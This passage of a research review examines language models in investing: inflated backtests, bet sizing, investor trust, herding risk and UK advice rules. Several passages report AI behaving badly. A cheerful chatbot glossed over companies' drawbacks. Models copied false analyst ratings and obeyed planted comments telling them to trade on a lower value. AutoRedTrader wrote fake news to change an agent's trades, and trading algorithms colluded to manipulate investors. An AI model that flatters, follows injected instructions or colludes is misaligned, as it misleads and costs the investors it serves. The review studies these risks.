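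A backtest can produce the false 90% even if the model never states its confidence. Suppose the model recalls the outcome on 75% of past dates and is right 60% of the time on the others. Its measured accuracy is 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 60% = 90%, and a trader who puts this figure into the Kelly rule stakes 80% of capital. On new dates the model has no outcomes to recall, so its accuracy is 60%.

Correcting the model's stated confidence against the same history would not help, because its claim of 90% would match its accuracy there. A short test on data from after the training cutoff would usually reveal an error this large. If the true accuracy is 60%, 20 independent forecasts are enough to reject the 90% claim about 95% of the time. They are too few to set the right stake, because the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

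### How models size their bets

The Kelly example is arithmetic. Ren and colleagues list its main claim, that miscalibration loses money through position sizing, as untested. Two trading experiments give partial evidence.

In the first season of Alpha Arena, the prompt tied the size of each position to the model's confidence score, a number from 0 to 1. The organiser had added this rule after the models made many small trades in early runs and lost their gains to fees. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a profitable trade in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, with about $10,300 in its account, bought Bitcoin contracts worth about $67,000 at a confidence of 0.72.

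Qwen3-Max routinely stated the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, and they finished first and last respectively. That match may be luck, as Nof1 wrote during the contest that confidence seemed unrelated to performance.

Elm Wealth, an investment firm, looked at bet sizes more directly in *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026). Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok played a game in which they saw a Wall Street Journal front page a day early, with any mention of market moves blacked out. They then bet on the S&P 500 and long-term government bonds, and could use borrowed money. The game covered 15 days from 2008 to 2022, and their instructions were to act as a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor.

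When Elm Wealth asked the models about betting on a biased coin, all four explained the Kelly rule correctly. But in the market game, their average bet on shares was 7 to 12 times their capital. At 12 times, an adverse move of 9% wipes out the account, and the US market has moved that much on seven days since 2000. The firm calculated that even a player with a strong record should have kept the account's daily volatility between 7.5% and 15%, while the models' was 19% to 39%. Gemini and Grok had positive average daily returns but ended with less money than they started with because their losses compounded.

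More reasoning did not reliably fix this. A stronger version of Claude, set to reason at length, halved its bets on shares, but the equivalent version of Gemini raised its average bet to almost 15 times its capital. Specific guidance worked better. When the prompt told the models to "read" the firm's own book on investment sizing before they played, their average bets on shares fell to between 1.1 and 3.3 times capital, and all four made money.

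Elm Wealth has an interest in that last result. The game also used days from before the models' training cutoffs, so some of the correct guesses may have come from recall. GPT-4o could name the exact date of nearly half the front pages in Lopez-Lira and colleagues' test. But the models guessed the direction correctly only 42% to 61% of the time, which was no good reason to bet ten times their capital. People also bet too much. When Elm Wealth gave 120 finance-trained adults $50 each to play, about a sixth lost everything.

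### Copied ratings and the option to decline

A confident answer may also depend on an opinion already in the prompt. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) gave 8,868 analyst reports to 19 models and asked the models for their own ratings. Each report opened with the analyst's rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. In a second version they removed the opening sentence, and in a third they replaced the analyst's rating with a false one.

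GPT-5 gave the same rating as the analyst 87% of the time when the analyst's rating was missing and 95% when it was included. When the rating shown was false, GPT-5 gave that rating 34% of the time. At most 13% of its answers would have matched the false rating by coincidence, because it disagreed with the analyst that often when the rating was missing. The false rating therefore changed at least a fifth of its answers, although GPT-5 still gave a different rating about two-thirds of the time. Across all the models, the rate of giving the false rating ranged from 11% to 60%, with no clear link to model size. Ren and colleagues' conclusion that models largely copy whatever rating they see is too strong.

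Hu and Zhao sorted the shares by their later returns into 30% bullish, 30% bearish and 40% neutral. The analysts were right 33% of the time, less than the 40% they would have scored by calling every share neutral. The models scored between 32% and 34% when they saw the analysts' rating. An investor who pastes in a bullish report and gets a bullish answer may think that two sources agree, when the model has partly repeated the report.

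One possible remedy is to let a model decline to forecast. In *FinAbstain*, Torres, Cheng and Huang (2026) propose a system that makes a forecast only when its uncertainty is below a set limit. Otherwise it looks for more evidence, reduces the position or passes the case to a person. Torres and colleagues state that they simulated all the numbers in a table where accuracy rises when the system may abstain. The table is therefore not evidence that abstaining works, though Ren and colleagues cite it as a finding.

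Better support comes from Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), who tested two kinds of confidence in models that classified news. One was the confidence the model stated, and the other, which they call inner confidence, comes from the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word. A portfolio built only on forecasts with high inner confidence had a Sharpe ratio about 20% higher than a portfolio built on all the forecasts, and the low-confidence forecasts earned no excess return. Stated confidence brought no comparable gain.

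Recall can also raise a model's inner confidence, as it may have done when Llama rated the Kodak headline. A trader who plans to skip low-confidence forecasts should therefore set the threshold using forecasts for dates after the model's training cutoff. Users of an ordinary chatbot can see only the confidence it states, not its inner confidence.

### What young investors believe about AI tools

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, surveyed 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 for *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*. They answered online on 24 July 2026 through Attest, a survey company. All of them owned investments or were considering buying some within a year.

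| Statement | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trust AI tools | 56% |
| Trust TV and radio | 47% |
| Trust the press | 46% |
| Trust social media influencers | 29% |
| Wrongly believe that AI-generated financial information is regulated | 44% |
| Think it is fine to make an investment decision based only on AI output | 38% |
| Wrongly expect compensation if AI advice goes wrong | 32% |
| Know that AI can give inaccurate information | 73% |
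| Understand the need to check the sources an AI tool cites | 86% |

With 666 people, chance alone could move these figures by about four percentage points either way. The sample leaves out older people and anyone not planning to invest, and people who answer online surveys may be more comfortable with AI than other people.

Since 86% accept that they should check sources and 38% think it is fine to rely on AI output alone, at least 24% hold both views, which are hard to reconcile. Some may count a quick look at the links as part of using the tool. Others may know they should check sources but not do it, and a survey of attitudes can't distinguish these groups. The 38% figure measures what people find acceptable, so the share who have actually invested on AI output alone could be much smaller.

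The mistaken belief that chatbots are regulated is more worrying, because it gives people a reason to be less careful. The FCA's rules do not cover general-purpose chatbots, so the 44% of the sample who assumed they had regulatory protection do not have it.

Other evidence suggests that people use AI as one source among several. In a survey covered by City AM's *Brits increasingly turning to ChatGPT for investment advice*, 81% of respondents used banks' websites for financial decisions, 76% asked family members and 75% turned to experts. The article describes trust in AI as limited, which differs from the FCA's figure of 56%, but the FCA surveyed only younger people interested in investing.

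Trust will matter more as tools start to act for their users. *FCA publishes outcome of Mills Review on AI-driven change* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, summarises an FCA study of AI in consumer finance that began in January 2026. The review's main message is that AI is moving from a back-office tool to a more autonomous part of financial services, including agents that act on a consumer's behalf. A person who reads a chatbot's answer still has to place the order and can reconsider before doing so, but an agent's customer may not get that chance.

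### Whether people can tell good advice from bad

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 64 participants, 60 of whom gave usable data. Each participant played an invented investor, such as a cautious saver who wants regular dividends. A chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, first asked about the investor's preferences. The participant then discussed four companies with the chatbot and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest in each. The researchers set the conversations at the end of 2023 so that the model could not recall what the shares did next.

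They scored the advice by comparing each participant's ranking with a financial expert's ranking for the same investor. The score is 1 if the rankings are identical and averages 0 for random rankings. Participants who used a chatbot without information about their preferences scored 0.11, and those who used a personalised one scored 0.31. When the chatbot had recorded more than half of the preferences correctly, the score was 0.48. Otherwise it was −0.23, so participants tended to favour the wrong companies.

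Participants barely noticed the difference between the two chatbots. On a seven-point scale, they rated the personalised chatbot higher for the information it provided, but about the same for competence, usefulness and trust. It also scored no higher on "The advisor understands my needs".

A separate group compared two personalised chatbots, one cheerful and outgoing and the other careful and reserved. Participants scored 0.12 after talking to the outgoing chatbot and 0.26 after the careful one, yet they were more willing to use the outgoing one again (5.5 against 4.9 out of 7). Participants whose preferences both chatbots had understood also felt more emotional trust in the outgoing one. The outgoing chatbot used more positive words and tended to pass over a company's serious drawbacks.

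Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that people may trust the worse adviser more. The preference for the outgoing manner is statistically clear, but the difference in the quality of advice is not. A ranking of four companies is a crude measure, and the scores of random rankings have a standard deviation of 0.58. With about 30 people per chatbot, the standard error of a difference between two averages is about 0.15, roughly the same as the 0.14 gap between the two manners. Participants who explained the preferences badly may have misunderstood them when ranking the companies, which could also explain the result for failed conversations.

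The experiment suggests that participants did not rate better advice more highly, and that a cheerful tone made them more willing to come back. They were playing a role with no money at stake, and the model was far weaker than current chatbots. Stronger models might give better advice, but the experiment provides no evidence that their users would be better at spotting the remaining errors.

Current chatbots still make errors. For *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper for Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity for stock recommendations, using three kinds of prompt that ranged from a simple question to a request for step-by-step reasoning. The recurring failures included misunderstanding financial concepts and relying on outdated information, both of which beginners are the least likely to catch.

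Competition with AI may also change how people bet. Elm Wealth opened its game to the public and let visitors play against the four models. Players who faced the models borrowed an average of 30 times their capital, compared with 25 times for those who played alone, and took the maximum allowed in 10% of plays, compared with 6%. The game used play money, and because the firm did not assign players to the two versions at random, bolder players may have chosen to compete.

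### The case for cheap advice

The alternative to a chatbot is often no adviser. The AI users in the survey that City AM covered had invested about £2,350 each on average. If an adviser charged £500 for a consultation, that would be 21% of the sum invested, more than most people could expect to gain over several years from better choices. A free or cheap chatbot can help these people even if its advice is worse than a professional's.

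Chatbots may not be much worse than human advisers at one part of the job, finding out an investor's preferences. In Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment, chatbots and a human expert conducted the same interviews. Both identified 78% of a growth-oriented investor's preferences, and the chatbots identified 82% of a cautious saver's, against the expert's 89%. For the third investor, a risk-taker who looks for undervalued companies, the chatbots identified only 53%, against the expert's 89%, and guessing would give 50%. Some of those errors occurred because participants confused terms such as "growth" and "value" shares, and some because the model recorded preferences that nobody had stated.

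Many money questions do not need a market forecast. Elm Wealth points out that in stock picking, one investor's gain above the market is another's loss. By contrast, everyone can make better choices at once about how much to save or how to divide savings between shares and bonds. Recall of past share prices also gives no false advantage on these questions. A chatbot can explain why an emergency fund should come before shares without predicting anything.

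The size of this benefit is still unknown. None of the studies described here compares the finances of people who used a chatbot with those of similar people who did not. Such a comparison would have to account for what the second group did instead, since a chatbot that is worse than an adviser may still be better than a tip from an influencer.

### The missing link between backtests and trust

None of this evidence shows that inflated backtests cause investors to trust AI. The FCA's results show how many young investors trust AI tools, but not why. Most of them have probably never seen a backtest of a language model. Their trust could equally well come from the tools' confident tone or from good experience with other tasks, and the experiment with the two manners gives some direct evidence that tone matters. Lopez-Lira and Tang's study, which first brought ChatGPT's stock-picking to the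 general press, tested the model on data from after its training cutoff, so recall cannot have inflated that result.

The link is more plausible for people who choose a product or strategy on its past results, such as a fund manager who sets position sizes from a backtest or a customer who picks a trading agent by its advertised return. To test this, researchers could randomly assign investors to see a trading agent's results from before its training cutoff, its results from after the cutoff, or no results, then compare how much money each group was willing to invest with the agent.

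## How many investors using a few models could trade alike

When thousands of investors make unrelated mistakes, some buy while others sell, and the mistakes largely cancel out before they move the price. When investors herd, meaning many make the same trades at the same time, their mistakes no longer cancel out.

Language models could cause herding by giving many investors the same views, reactions or false information. A chatbot may recommend the same few shares to everyone who asks. Trading software may apply the same rule for cutting risk to thousands of accounts, so that they all sell at once when the market falls. Many models may also draw on the same false report. Similar positions and automatic selling caused trouble long before chatbots. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, notes that quantitative funds with similar holdings sold them together in August 2007. In October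 1987, investors held $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under formulas that called for selling as prices fell.

### Why more users need not mean more independent decisions

Suppose N investors each form a view of a share, and ρ is the average correlation between the views of any two of them. It is 0 if their views are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The effective number of independent investors is:

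N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

This is the number of unrelated investors whose average view would vary as much as the whole group's. If ρ is 0, it equals N. If ρ is 0.5, ten investors count as 1.8, a hundred as 1.98 and a million as almost exactly 2. For large N the formula approaches 1/ρ, so after the first few dozen investors, each new one adds almost nothing to the total.

Investors whose decisions are correlated can produce a much larger net order than investors who decide independently. Suppose each of a million investors typically buys or sells $100 of a share on a given day. If they decide independently, purchases and sales mostly cancel out, and the net order is typically about $100,000. If the correlation between any two investors' decisions is 0.5, it is typically about $71 million.

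Investors can make more than two different trades even when the count is two. If views are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, any two users still lean in opposite directions about a third of the time, so anyone comparing a few accounts would see plenty of variety.

### Where the figure of two comes from

Kohli, an independent researcher, estimates ρ for investors who take advice from AI agents:

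ρ = (1 − h) × [c + (1 − c) × H]

h is the share of the variation in views that comes from each client's own circumstances, which Kohli sets at 0.4. Of the rest, c is the share common to all providers' models, set at 0.48. H is the probability that two random clients use the same provider. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H 0.66. These values give ρ = 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49, or about 2.0 effective investors.

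The figure is 2.7 using the market shares of companies that sell models to businesses, where the leaders are closer in size. It would be only 3.5 even if every client used a different provider, because the outputs of different models are partly similar.

Of the three inputs, only H comes from market data, and it covers all chatbot users, whether or not they invest. Kohli gives no source for h and varies it from 0.2 to 0.9 elsewhere in the study. Over that range, the formula gives between 1.5 and 12 effective investors. Any positive correlation produces a bound, but the value of this one is uncertain by a factor of eight.

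The value of c comes from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026). Ross, So and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied recent price moves, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between a share's price and its true value. For each model, they removed the part of its trades that the price gap explained and compared what was left across models. Averaging more models reduced the variance of this remainder only to about 0.010, roughly half the 0.021 for a single model.

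Pairs of more capable models agreed more on their remaining trades, while sharing a developer made no detectable difference. The evidence on developers is thin because the seven models came from four companies, and probably only three of the 21 pairs shared a developer. The pairs also aren't independent, since each model appears in several of them, so the link with capability is less certain than a t-statistic of about 4 would normally indicate.

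All seven models also read identical scenarios, so they probably agreed partly because they were reacting to the same facts about momentum and analysts' opinions. People given those scenarios might have agreed too, but the experiment had no human comparison. But most of the models were small, so if agreement rises with capability, the strongest current models agree more than these did.

### Kohli's simulated market

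Kohli built an agent-based model, a simulation in which many investors follow rules and their combined trades move the market, to find out what such agreement does to prices. About 3,000 clients, each with an AI adviser, trade 20 large US companies. The program generates the underlying price movements by cutting real daily returns from 1990 to 2022 into blocks averaging 20 days and reshuffling them. In the baseline, the clients hold 5% of the market.

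Each adviser forms views on the 20 shares and tilts the client's portfolio towards the ones it favours. The tilts change only when the client talks to the adviser, which happens more often after large market moves. A separate risk check runs every day. For half of the clients, it sells shares when estimated volatility rises above a target. For 30%, it halves the client's shares once the account has fallen 15% from its peak. The software carries out all these trades at once. The advisers are formulas rather than language models, and Kohli sets their correlations from the figures above.

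Kohli mainly measured how far the clients' own trading pushed down the index over five days, in the worst 1% of cases. The fall was 62 basis points when clients held 1% of the market, 141 at 5% and 216 at 15%. Kohli also simulated a traditional automated adviser with identical views that reviewed each account once a month, on staggered dates. The always-on version caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large.

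Synchronised automation, not the concentration of providers, drove the market-wide selling. Moving from fully independent views to a single provider changed tail selling little and, if anything, reduced it. An adviser that favours one share buys it and sells another, so shared views mostly move money between companies rather than out of the market. The whole market falls when risk rules make everyone sell everything at the same time.

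Shared views caused crowding in individual shares. When Kohli let the advisers trade more boldly on their views, extreme five-day moves in single shares grew from 390 to 485 basis points, while tail selling in the index hardly changed. In 240 simulated markets with random settings, the concentration of providers did not help predict later tail selling. A measure based on the clients' combined trades, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the variation in that selling.

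Kohli then replayed seven real market falls with AI-advised clients added. With clients holding 10% of the market, the 2020 crash was about 858 basis points deeper, so these 20 shares would have fallen about 48% instead of 39.7%. The extra fall was 253 basis points in 1998 and 178 in 2011. In 2008 the low point was 148 basis points less deep, because the clients had sold early and were buying again before the market reached it. The much-quoted 2020 figure is the largest of the seven and comes from a fast crash.

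The table shows how much different changes altered tail selling in the baseline market.

| Change | Effect on tail selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% |
| Twice as much personalisation of views | +6% |
| Orders spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on clients' combined trading when it gets heavy | −35% |
| Different risk settings for different clients | −52% |
| Spread orders, cap and different settings together | −63% |

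Staggering orders alone removes about a quarter of the tail selling, and the 63% reduction requires all three measures. The best measure also depends on the rule. Varied settings worked best against volatility targets, which react to a signal everyone sees on the same day. Slower selling worked best against the 15% loss rule, because each large sale lowers prices and pushes more accounts past their limits.

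### The assumptions behind the 858 basis points

The size of the effect depends heavily on how Kohli converts trades into price changes:

price change = daily volatility × √(unabsorbed orders / normal daily volume)

If clients who hold 10% of the market sell a quarter of their shares, they sell 2.5% of all shares, which in this model is about six days of normal trading. With daily volatility of 3.5%, the formula gives a price drop of 3.5% × √6, or 8.6%, before any of the orders are absorbed. The simulation reached its result differently, but this rough calculation shows that a loss of that size can happen without an elaborate chain reaction.

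The square-root law also keeps the simulated market stable, because each additional sale moves the price less than the one before. Doubling the clients' share from 5% to 10% raised the extra fall in 2020 from 610 to 858 basis points, almost exactly a factor of √2. When the relationship between sales and price was linear instead and every account had risk rules, tail selling more than tripled as the clients' share rose from 5% to 20%. When Kohli made buyers withdraw more sharply in a crisis, one of three simulated markets collapsed. The square-root law is well supported for ordinary large orders but is least certain in a crash.

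The replay also adds the clients' selling to a price record that already includes a crash. Kohli notes that investors had up to $2 trillion in strategies that manage volatility, and some of those investors presumably sold in March 2020. If AI-advised clients had replaced investors who were selling anyway, the extra fall would have been smaller. Other investors in the model never anticipate the sales or buy at the lower prices, though Kohli acknowledges that such traders could reduce the fall or deepen it.

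Identical risk settings also matter, because varying them removes about half of the tail selling. A real population that already uses different limits would therefore start from a much lower figure. The 50% and 30% shares of clients with each rule are assumptions, as is the 10% of the market. The largest digital advice platform that Kohli cites advises on $344.6 billion, while a tenth of the US stock market would be several trillion dollars.

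The finding that concentration does not matter for the whole market follows largely from treating views as preferences for some stocks over others. A chatbot might instead tell millions of worried users to move into cash. Kohli's main simulation largely rules this out because each client keeps a fixed long-run fraction of wealth in stocks.

These objections affect the levels more than the ranking of remedies. The combined measures cut tail selling by 59% to 70% in all 14 alternative settings that Kohli tried, but two sets of runs with what appear to be the same baseline settings gave 141 and 195 basis points.

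### When many models read the same false report

An error in one provider's model moves the market much more if that provider has most of the clients. Kohli gave some advisers a falsely pessimistic view for five days. When the error reached only the dominant provider, which had 80% of clients, the index fell by up to 105 basis points. When it reached only one of ten equal-sized providers, the index fell by 19 basis points. When it reached every provider, the index fell by 122 to 128 basis points, whatever their market shares.

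This narrows an apparent disagreement with Nagaraj and Lee's *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which argues that adding more trading agents on a shared model does not spread the risk, and recommends using different models or putting hard limits on the agents' total orders. The paper focuses on a deliberate attack that triggers irreversible trades, a case in which Kohli's simulation also favours a mix of models. The two studies still disagree about whether different models would help during ordinary selling in a falling market.

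Ross and colleagues tested false information on actual language models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a Gemini Flash model each traded a single share in a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The models saw a noisy estimate of the share's true value, which jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. As models replaced random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value because the models agreed on something accurate.

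Then the researchers added eight comments to every prompt, all claiming that the value estimate was 25% to 30% too high and telling the models to trade on a lower one. With only models in the market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the level with random traders alone. Sonnet traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% with neutral comments.

That test is harsh because the comments were unanimous, never stopped and included an instruction, and the models had no other source to check. A real rumour would compete with other reports. But less forceful false information can also change a trade. Ren and colleagues describe AutoRedTrader, a program that writes fake financial news and refines it according to an agent's reactions. Of its fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. When Hu and Zhao planted a false rating,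 the models they tested gave the same rating about 30% of the time on average. Using different chatbots gives users little protection if one widely shared report misleads their models in the same way.

### A shared taste for large companies

Models also tend to favour the same well-known companies. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) collected 567,000 recommendations from seven models and found a consistent preference for some products, including the shares of Apple and Microsoft. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that most models preferred large companies and contrarian strategies, which bet against recent price moves. The models often kept their first judgement when shown evidence against it.

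This is weaker evidence of herding than it looks. Apple and Microsoft are among the largest companies in the US market, so an adviser who recommended a plain index fund would also put a lot of money into them. Only a preference beyond their market weight would push their prices up relative to other shares, so that weight is the useful comparison.

*One Size Fits None* (2026) compares the portfolios that models suggest for different clients. Web search made each portfolio more diversified with all four models tested, but with three of them it also made different clients' portfolios more alike. A client who saw only their own portfolio would notice the added diversification but not the similarity. Similar portfolios are harmless if they all hold a broad index fund, but riskier if they all hold the same few fashionable shares.

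Shared recall of market history is one possible reason different models might reach similar views. Developers train their models on overlapping text, so models from different companies may recall the same winning stocks and favour them. This would fit the findings that GPT-4o recalled the prices of the largest companies far better than those of small ones, and that GPT-5.6 Luna held more shares when it was given real company names than when the names were masked. Using different providers would not help much if all their models recalled the same decade of rising technology stocks.

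None of the herding studies described here measured how much of the agreement between models comes from recall. Kohli's 0.48 could reflect recall, sound reasoning about the same facts, or both. A direct test would be to ask several models to choose among the same companies, once with real names and once with masked names and dates, and compare how strongly their choices correlate each time. As in a backtest, a drop in correlation after masking would give only an upper limit on the part that recall explains.

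Findings seem to conflict even on how models react to recent prices. Kohli relies on research in which models expected recent returns to continue about three times as strongly as people did, while Lee and colleagues found that models preferred contrarian strategies. The difference may arise because models were asked for a forecast in one case and a choice of strategy in the other. It matters little for Kohli's result, since tail selling was 200 basis points with no expectation that returns would continue and 179 with that expectation at three times the usual strength.

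### Experiments in which models herd less than people

People herd for reasons that may not apply to software, such as fear of missing out. In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI: Taming the Animal Spirits*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment that economists ran in 2009 with 32 finance professionals. Traders take turns buying or selling an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each sees what earlier traders did and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A trader who ignores the signal to follow the crowd is herding.

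On average, four models (two versions of Claude, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro) followed their private signals in 61% of decisions in the basic version, compared with 46% for the professionals. In another version, traders with a signal knew that there was news, but the market maker, who sets the price, did not. There the models followed their signals in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%. Unlike people, who sometimes copied the crowd, the models always traded against it when they ignored their signals.

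Individual models differed widely from the average. In the basic version, Llama followed its signal 98% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro did so only 37% and 38% of the time, less often than the professionals. In most of their other decisions, these two models acted on one kind of signal and stayed out of the market on the other.

The models avoided herding mainly because they made the mistake of ignoring what other traders knew. In one round, the price was 62 after four earlier traders had bought and one had sold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that the asset was worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it would buy after a good signal and sell after a bad one. With the earlier purchases also counted as evidence, the asset was worth 96 after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, so a trader should have bought either way.

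When Hansen and Lee (2026) added guidance on making the best decision, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the version with the uninformed market maker, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15.0. The higher payoff would give a trading firm a strong reason to add such guidance. The models also followed their signals in 99% of decisions when green meant good news and red meant bad news, but in only 51% when the researchers swapped the colours.

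The experiment measures imitation, which is different from getting the same advice. Each simulated trader received its own signal and so had independent information to follow. A million people who ask one chatbot about the same share do not have independent information, so they can trade alike without looking at each other's orders, even if the model always follows its own signal.

Other laboratory evidence is similarly mixed. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), model traders did not reliably produce the large price bubbles that people create in these experiments, but their strategies varied less than people's. *Ex Machina Financial Stability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulated investors deciding whether to pull their money out of a fund. The language models held differing beliefs about what would happen, which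 weakened their coordination. Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) simulated a stock market in which the models followed the strategies in their prompts, so similar prompts could make them trade alike. How much real users' prompts differ may therefore matter as much as which model they use.

### What happens to trading when ChatGPT goes down

Nobody can observe the market without language models, so Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used ChatGPT outages during trading hours to test whether investors rely on it. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to Alvin Lee in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*.

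The fall in trading volume was larger for companies with fresh news and for those whose owners included many short-term institutional investors. This suggests that people were using ChatGPT to digest news before trading, but it doesn't show whether they made the same trades. Cheng and colleagues also found that prices better reflected companies' long-run prospects when investors used ChatGPT. Cheng told Lee that this improvement came from a fairly small number of users, and that if nearly everyone relied on one tool there would "only be one voice in the market".

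*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) tests directly for herding. It compares each five-minute interval during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with the same time of day on the previous five trading days, for 2,340 US stocks. During outages, individual investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and measures of disagreement about each stock rose. Stocks also moved together less, with one common movement explaining 11.4% of the variation in returns during outages and 17.0% at other times. The market-wide part of volatility fell by 27.5%, and the company-specific part fell by 12.1%.

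This is the most direct field evidence that access to a chatbot makes investors trade alike, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. A 5.6% fall in trading by individuals, who are only part of the market, would have to remove more than a quarter of market-wide volatility. The sample has 1.56 million observations, but all stocks share the same market movement at any moment, so there are only 21 events for measuring market-wide volatility. A few outages on quiet days could produce much of the result. As a check, He repeated the trading-volume test using the day before each outage. The effect was negative but not statistically significant (t-statistics of −1.3 and −1.6), so trading may already have been a little slow.

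Both outage studies found that prices reacted less to trades, and moved less, while ChatGPT was down. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to fewer well-informed trades, while He attributes it to less herding. Later prices can help decide between these explanations, because informed trades should move prices permanently and an overreaction should reverse. In He's data, when ChatGPT was available, heavy selling by individuals predicted further falls for some minutes and a rebound after three to five days. No such reversal followed heavy buying, so the evidence supports overreaction only for selling.

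Other field data do not settle whether language models make investors trade alike. A study of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT found that investors' holdings became more correlated and their portfolios more volatile during the ban, so ChatGPT had apparently been helping them to diversify. Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, studied real conversations and found that the overall tone of a platform's answers correlated with that day's unusual returns. The answers may have moved prices, or both may have responded to the same news.

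Studies of AI outages also miss trading software that keeps running without the model. *AIDA* (2026) matched a registry of 5,868 AI outages with trading on two cryptocurrency networks. Developers launched about a quarter fewer trading programs on one network during OpenAI outages, but existing programs traded as usual on both. If risk rules like those in Kohli's simulation run on separate software, switching off the chatbot would not stop them from triggering sales at the same time.

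A broker that runs trading agents could use its account records to test whether customers who use the same model trade more alike than customers who use different ones, comparing orders placed on the same days by customers with similar holdings. Ren and colleagues found no study that applied standard measures of herding to live agents, and *Agentic Trading* (2026) identifies the effect of many agents on a market as a critical research gap.

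### Coordination among learning algorithms

A different risk is that trading algorithms learn to cooperate. In simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), algorithms coordinated their trades without being told to and earned more than they could have in full competition. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats the profitable ones. In later research by Dou and Goldstein, AI speculators with good information could jointly manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026).

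Hansen and Lee distinguish this coordination from herding, in which investors trade alike without coordinating. Herding investors usually do not gain from it, and often lose when they all sell into the same falling market. Coordinating algorithms profit at the expense of the investors on the other side of their trades, because each algorithm accounts for how the others respond. Different risk settings for each client would reduce automatic selling, but would not necessarily stop algorithms that have learned that cooperation is profitable.

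## Rules on investment advice from chatbots

An investor's chance of recovering money lost after following bad advice depends largely on who gave the advice. An authorised adviser has far more legal duties to a client than the company behind a general chatbot does. The legal line between activities that need a financial licence and those that do not is called the regulatory perimeter, and lawyers and officials in Britain argued through much of 2026 about which side of it chatbots fall on.

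### What an authorised adviser owes a client

A British adviser must find out about a client's finances, aims and experience before recommending an investment, and may recommend only suitable ones. For example, a client who plans to retire in two years might ask about putting their whole pension into a fund of technology shares. An adviser who says yes without considering what a 40% fall would do to the client's retirement has probably broken the rule, even if the fund then rises. A client has no claim just because a suitable investment lost money.

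A client with a complaint goes first to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes free for consumers and can order the firm to pay. If the firm has failed, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme may pay instead, up to a limit. Advisers also carry professional indemnity insurance, as PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) notes, so there is usually money to pay a successful claim.

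The FCA wrote in its March 2026 report on the perimeter that people who ask a general chatbot for investment advice cannot turn to the Ombudsman or the compensation scheme. The Ombudsman gives the same warning in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*. Ordinary consumer law may sometimes help, but *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) cites a 2025 Law Commission finding that how well this law works can depend on the context. Users could also sue the AI company, but they would have to show that the company owed them a duty over the answer and that the answer caused their loss.

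The suitability rules do little about backtests inflated by recall. They concern the fit between a client and an investment, and don't specifically require anyone to check whether a model's past forecasts came from recall. A tool could collect all the relevant details about a client, such as age and savings, recommend a suitable fund, and still give a false impression of how well it picks funds.

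### One pension question, three kinds of tool

Suppose a customer with a personal pension types, "Should I move my pension into this fund?"

| Who replies | Need for FCA authorisation | Who is answerable under financial rules | Where the customer can complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's own tool | The bank already has it | The bank and its senior managers | The bank, then the Ombudsman |
| A specialised advice app | Very likely | The app's owner, if authorised | The owner, then the Ombudsman if the owner is authorised |
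| A general chatbot | None, in the FCA's view | Nobody | The AI company or the courts |

Firms remain responsible for AI services that third parties supply, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), so a bank is answerable even if its tool runs on another company's model. The FCA repeated in November that the duties of firms using AI agents stay with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026)). If the model was at fault, the bank may have a contract claim against the supplier, but the customer doesn't have to pursue the supplier.

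A bank can limit its responsibility by saying less. If it explains what the fund holds without recommending it, that counts as guidance. Since April 2026, firms with the right permission can also offer targeted support, suggestions designed for a group of customers with common characteristics. The Ombudsman will consider complaints about these suggestions too, according to its *Joint statement by the FCA and Financial Ombudsman on targeted support*. Only full advice takes account of the individual customer, and it carries the full suitability duty. Firms told Mills that they cannot offer the personalised help that unregulated AI platforms provide. Their customers may therefore get vaguer answers than users of those platforms, despite having more protection.

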